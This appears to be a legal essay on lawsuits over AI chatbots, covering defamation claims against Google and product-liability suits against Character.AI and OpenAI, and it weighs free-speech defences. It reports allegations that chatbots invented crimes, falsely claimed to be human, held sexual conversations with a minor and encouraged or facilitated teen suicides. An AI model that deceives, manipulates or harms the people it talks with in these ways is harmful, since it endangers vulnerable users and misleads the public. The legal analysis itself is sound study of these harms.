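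This is modest support for Volokh, because the test was easy to pass. A Delaware complaint survives a motion to dismiss if success is possible, even if improbable. Adams had not seen Starbuck's letters, and she accepted that they might have listed all 22 statements and reached the people who could have fixed the problem. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible for the output acted with actual malice. That could be difficult when large teams build and run the system. Walters also got past a motion to dismiss, but he later lost.

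Some of Starbuck's other evidence comes from the chatbot itself, an unusual approach that Calvert discusses. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and that it gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Neither statement seems reliable, because a chatbot that can invent a rape accusation can also invent a confession. The case may still produce better evidence, such as internal emails about his letters. Starbuck brought a similar suit against Meta and later dropped it, according to Claims Journal (2026).

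James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results. Complaints there face a stricter test than in Delaware. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene alleges that Google described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence, that he complained within days and Google privately apologised, and that an AI Overview repeated the claim in June 2026. If he can prove this, he will have something close to Volokh's case.

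But Keene also objects to newer statements, such as one from September 2026 that calls him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google would not learn that this is false from a letter about a life sentence. Chatbots vary their answers, so a victim may have to send a new letter for each new false statement. Courts could decide that after enough complaints about one person, a company is reckless if it keeps generating biographies of that person unchecked. Neither Adams nor Durkin seems to have settled this question, and much of the practical value of a remedy based on notice depends on the answer.

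### A plaintiff who lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a better claim than either man. Customers cancelled contracts in late 2024. Some told the company that Google searches had led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The company sued Google in March 2025.

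Wolf River alleges that it lost business and that readers believed the output, neither of which Walters could allege. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it will need to prove only negligence. It would still have to show what a careful company would have done differently, which Walters failed to show, and it will probably need an expert to do so. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. There seems to have been no ruling on the merits since.

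### The Munich ruling

A German court has ruled against Google on similar facts. According to UTS (2026), two publishers in Munich found that if someone searched for their names and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", the AI Overview falsely linked them to scams. The publishers sent Google a formal warning, but PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on February 10, 2026, still returned much the same answer.

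The Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable on May 28, 2026. It reasoned that the AI Overview had combined material from several sources into a new answer, so Google was responsible for its own statement and not just for links to other people's. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, the judges disagreed because nothing in the text suggested that it was unreliable. Cason took a very different view of the reader, although Riehl had received far more warnings than someone glancing at a search page.

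The court ordered Google to stop making the false claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*). The order is a preliminary injunction and is not final. Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

German law lets a claimant obtain such an order without proving fault, so the publishers didn't need to show what anyone at Google knew. The neighbour might well prefer an order to damages, since it would stop the burglary story before another tenant read it. He would have little chance of getting one early in an American case, because US courts regard orders forbidding a statement as prior restraints on speech and rarely grant them before a full hearing has found the statement defamatory. If Lyons is right that chatbot output is speech, the same rule would protect the chatbot's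 developer.

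## Do product-liability claims over chatbots survive Lyons's free-speech argument?

Defamation law helps people whom a chatbot describes falsely, but users harmed by a chatbot, or their families, usually sue for negligence or product liability. Lyons thinks the First Amendment will defeat most of these suits. His argument is strong against claims over particular sentences but weaker against claims over a missing age check or warning, partly because of what he accepts elsewhere in the essay.

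Lyons argues in his March 26, 2026 essay that suits over unprotected speech, such as defamation, can proceed, but that laws and lawsuits aimed at a chatbot's message face strict scrutiny. He expects courts to strike down bans on non-obscene pornography, bans on messages that promote self-harm or anorexia, and laws that require chatbots to be viewpoint-neutral. He says privacy rules, disclosure mandates and content-neutral age verification face only intermediate scrutiny.

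### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, at 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after a character asked him to "come home" to it. This account comes from his mother's complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept her allegations as true when it ruled on the motions to dismiss.

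Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and allegedly some of the technology. She claimed negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among other things. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of her claims go forward. Conway held that the company owed Sewell a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact and because Garcia had not been the target of the conduct or present for it.

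The company also argued that its app was a service, which would put it outside product liability. Conway acknowledged that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. But a Florida trial court had allowed a product claim against Lyft by someone who was hit by a Lyft driver and said the app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned the app, not any idea in it. Conway made the same distinction and held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

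She classified the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content as design, and the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content. She accepted that conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

That reasoning is too broad, since a publisher's choices also make every harmful sentence in a book possible. The Lyft comparison is also imperfect, because a screen can distract a driver whatever it displays, whereas Garcia would have had no case if the characters had only helped her son with algebra. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, as Christian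 Dobson Santiago notes in *The Listener's First Amendment*.

Lyons concedes that Garcia's approach resembles *Corley*. The court in that case applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what a piece of code did, which was to defeat DVD copy protection, rather than what it expressed. Lyons still thinks Garcia's suit was content-based, because the alleged harm "flows entirely from what the chatbot said". Strict scrutiny would then apply, and he rates the chance of success as "dim".

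A good deal of precedent supports Lyons. A mother who blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide lost in *Watters v. TSR*, and the families of school-shooting victims lost to makers of games and films in *James v. Meow Media*. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds "a mountain of case-law precedent" for the company's claim that courts regularly dismiss such suits at the outset.

### Four allegations, taken one at a time

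Lyons gives a single answer for the whole suit. A court could instead examine each alleged defect separately, and the answers would differ.

**No age check.** An age check works the same way whatever the chatbot later says. If Florida required one for every companion app, Lyons would apply intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court applied that test in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages, even though that law singled out sexual material. It is hard to see why the test should become stricter when a jury finds that a company was careless to operate without the same check.

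Lyons could reply that a statute requiring age checks needs no proof of injury. Garcia would have to prove that the lack of an age check led to her son's death, and her evidence would be the conversations. A jury would also think a check necessary only if it thought the conversations dangerous. The statute and the lawsuit do differ in this way, but a legislature that requires age checks also has conversations like these in mind.

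The First Amendment does not always bar a claim because the harm came through words. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a political campaign worker confidentiality and then printed his name, and he lost his job. All his losses came from what the newspapers published. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar his suit, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone, whatever they print. *Cohen* doesn't settle Garcia's case, because the newspapers had taken on that duty voluntarily, but it does show that Lyons needs to establish more than that speech caused the harm.

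So his allowance for age verification does not fit well with his treatment of *Garcia*. He could reconcile them by holding that a state may order a company to check ages but that a parent may not recover damages if the company doesn't. That would be an odd position for someone who argued two months later that litigation after the fact is better than federal approval in advance.

The allegation has a factual weakness, though. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024, and Sewell was 14, so an age check enforcing the company's own rating would have let him in. Garcia would need to argue for a higher age limit or a separate version for teenagers. If that version differed only in what its characters could talk about, the claim would again be about content.

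The allegation that the app gave its characters a human-like persona covers several features. The app displayed a moving ellipsis, as if the character were typing, which conveys almost nothing and looks like a design feature. The characters also stuttered and wrote "Uhm", and many insisted that they were real people. A stutter is part of how a character speaks, and a law against stuttering characters in novels would plainly be content-based, so Lyons's argument is strong on this point. Dobson Santiago, who is more sympathetic to design claims, makes much the same point. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective regardless of what it communicates, but when a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate language, the defect "consists in what it says to him".

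The characters' insistence that they are human is different because it is false, and Garcia treated it as a deceptive trade practice. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. But a character's line in a role-play isn't obviously advertising, and a user who asks to talk to a fictional queen may expect her to stay in character. Garcia's claim would be stronger against characters that the app presented as licensed therapists, although Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed they were licensed.

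A duty to warn would require the company to add a warning but not to change the chatbot's replies. Lyons places disclosure mandates in the easier category, so under his own scheme a failure-to-warn claim should get intermediate scrutiny. *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom case, is a precedent against such a claim. The Ninth Circuit also refused to make the publisher print a warning, reasoning that a publisher can't know what to warn about without analysing the facts in each book. Garcia, however, alleged a general danger of the app that the defendants already knew about, which is easier to warn about. Google employees had raised concerns that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text.

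Causation is harder to prove. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who ignored the warnings she was given can't blame the lack of a better one. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. That is plausible, because his parents had already taken away his phone and found him a therapist.

If Garcia sought damages over particular sentences, such as a character's request that her son come home to it, a court would have to decide what those words meant and whether anyone should have written them. Her claim would be content-based, so strict scrutiny would normally apply. The request was also ambiguous, so it would be hard to call it incitement, which requires intent to bring about imminent lawless action.

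The sexual messages are different because sexual material can be obscene for minors even when adults have a right to it, and states may keep it from children. Lyons lists obscenity as unprotected but doesn't discuss this rule. Garcia also relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for viewers under 16, and Conway let that claim proceed. Even some claims about content might therefore survive Lyons's test if a plaintiff could connect the sexual messages to the death.

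Under strict scrutiny, a court must also consider whether the state could have used less restrictive means. For a harmful sentence, the obvious alternatives are an age check and a warning. If the court treated claims over those measures as content-based too, it would be rejecting the alternatives it is supposed to look for.

### Is Snyder the right precedent?

Lyons relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) for his claim that relabelling a suit doesn't change the test. Picketers had stood on public land about 1,000 feet from a Marine's funeral, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred the large jury verdict the Marine's father had won against them. The court pointed out that people standing in the same spot with patriotic signs would have faced no liability. This helps Lyons because the court treated liability under a general tort as a penalty for a message.

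But the court also wrote that the outcome depended largely on whether the speech was of public or private concern. It stressed that the picketers stood in a public place and addressed public issues, and it called its holding narrow. A chatbot's intimate messages to a boy in his bedroom are not sent in public and don't address public issues. *Snyder* leaves open how far the First Amendment protects private speech that causes distress, so it doesn't support the general rule that Lyons takes from it.

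*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the video-game case from his earlier essay, would support Lyons's argument better. The court there ruled against a law meant to protect children, without asking whether the games dealt with public issues. A role-play with a fictional queen is also closer to a video game than to a picket line. But *Brown* concerned a ban on selling games because of what they depicted, and it doesn't cover a company's failure to find out who its users are.

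*Winter* and *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) show the range of possible answers on liability for harmful words. The publisher in *Winter* sold the same book to everyone and knew nothing about the two readers who ate the mushrooms. In *Carter*, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts had urged her boyfriend by text and phone to go through with his suicide when he hesitated. The state's highest court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter, holding that the First Amendment did not protect reckless words that were part of a crime and caused a particular person's death.

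*Carter* shows a gap in Lyons's list of unprotected speech, which omits speech integral to a crime. The gap is narrow, since Minnesota's highest court held in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide, but not for merely advising or encouraging one.

A chatbot company resembles both Carter and the publisher. Its system responds to one person at a time and can adapt to what that person reveals, as Carter did. But there may be no employee who knows what the system is saying, and in that respect the company is more like the publisher. Plaintiffs who want to rely on *Carter* will have to show that somebody at the company was reckless. Evidence that engineers knew their model tended to encourage suicidal users to kill themselves would help, especially if managers released it anyway.

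### Product or service

Before a court reaches the First Amendment, it may have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Sharkey argues that courts should treat it as one. She traces product liability to *MacPherson v. Buick*, the early twentieth-century case that let injured people sue a car's manufacturer even if they had bought the car from a dealer. In her account, judges changed the law because cars endangered people on a new scale, and they changed it again for mass-produced goods. She wants courts to ask whether a claim arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, rather than whether that thing is tangible. Under that test, the scale of harm AI can cause is enough to make it a product.

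She also explains that the law exempts services because courts did not want to hold doctors, architects and accountants strictly liable for their professional judgement. That reason is weaker for a chatbot that advises millions of people with no professional behind each answer. She argues that liability would also produce information, because a company that may have to pay for injuries has a reason to keep testing its system after release. Drug makers already have to monitor their products this way.

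*Winter* conflicts with her view less than it first appears to. The Ninth Circuit accepted that aeronautical charts can be products because pilots use them as technical tools, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. By that reasoning, a chatbot that miscalculates a drug dose is like a faulty chart, while one that plays a character or discusses the meaning of life is closer to a book.

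Calling a chatbot a product would not answer Lyons's objection, however. A newspaper is also a product, and the First Amendment still protects its contents. The usual test for a design defect even strengthens his objection in one respect, because jurors must weigh a design's benefits against its risks. If the design is a way of talking, they would be deciding whether that kind of talk is worth having, which free-speech law is meant to prevent. They could weigh the benefits of an age check without making that judgment.

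### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* will probably test these arguments further. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)). OpenAI denies that it caused the death, and responded that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

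In February 2026, a California court coordinated *Raine* with similar cases in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and Schulman doesn't appear to have ruled on that argument yet.

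Some plaintiffs also rely on criminal law. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that four of the early suits accuse OpenAI of breaking California's statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This comes close to *Carter*, but it is hard to show that a company acted deliberately when its staff never saw the conversation.

The newest family's suit combines claims about speech with claims about what the software did. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics. Lyons's argument is strongest here, because a court should hesitate before awarding damages for a discussion of Stoic philosophy. But the suit also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias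 asked whether he should kill himself, and that it agreed to schedule social media posts for after his death. Scheduling a post is an action by the software, so *Corley* fits that allegation better than *Snyder* does. The failure to intervene is harder to classify, because the software would have to read the messages to know when to act.

Federal courts have said little about this so far. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but he did so because of the limits of the parallel state cases, not because of any view on speech, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A Florida case may go further. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court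 to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She responded that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

State governments have found a way to sue that largely avoids Lyons's objection. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims to parents and customers that its products were safe. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, and the chatbot's replies matter only as evidence that the claims were untrue. This is an ordinary use of consumer-protection law, which Lyons praised when Massachusetts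 proposed it.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed features such as endless scrolling and automatic play to keep children hooked. The verdict shows that a design claim against a communications company can survive a First Amendment defense in a trial court and persuade a jury. The trial was the first of several test cases drawn from thousands of similar suits. In August, lawyers were still arguing over how to hold the second and third, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

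The Los Angeles case gives less support to product liability than the plaintiffs in *Raine* might like. The court had ruled earlier that social media platforms are not "products" under product-liability law, and had let the negligence claims continue. Judge Schulman doesn't have to follow another trial judge, but OpenAI can cite that ruling to argue that ChatGPT is a service. If he agrees, the families will still have their negligence claims, but will have to prove that the company was careless.

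Design is also easier to separate from content on social media than in a chatbot. Other users write most of the posts and the company builds the feed that delivers them, so a jury can fault endless scrolling without judging any post. OpenAI's system writes the replies itself. Chatbots have some comparable features, such as letting a child talk for any length of time at night, and a plaintiff could challenge those without quoting any replies. But she would have to prove that the long hours caused the harm, and the company's lawyers would argue, as Lyons does, that the chatbot's words caused it.
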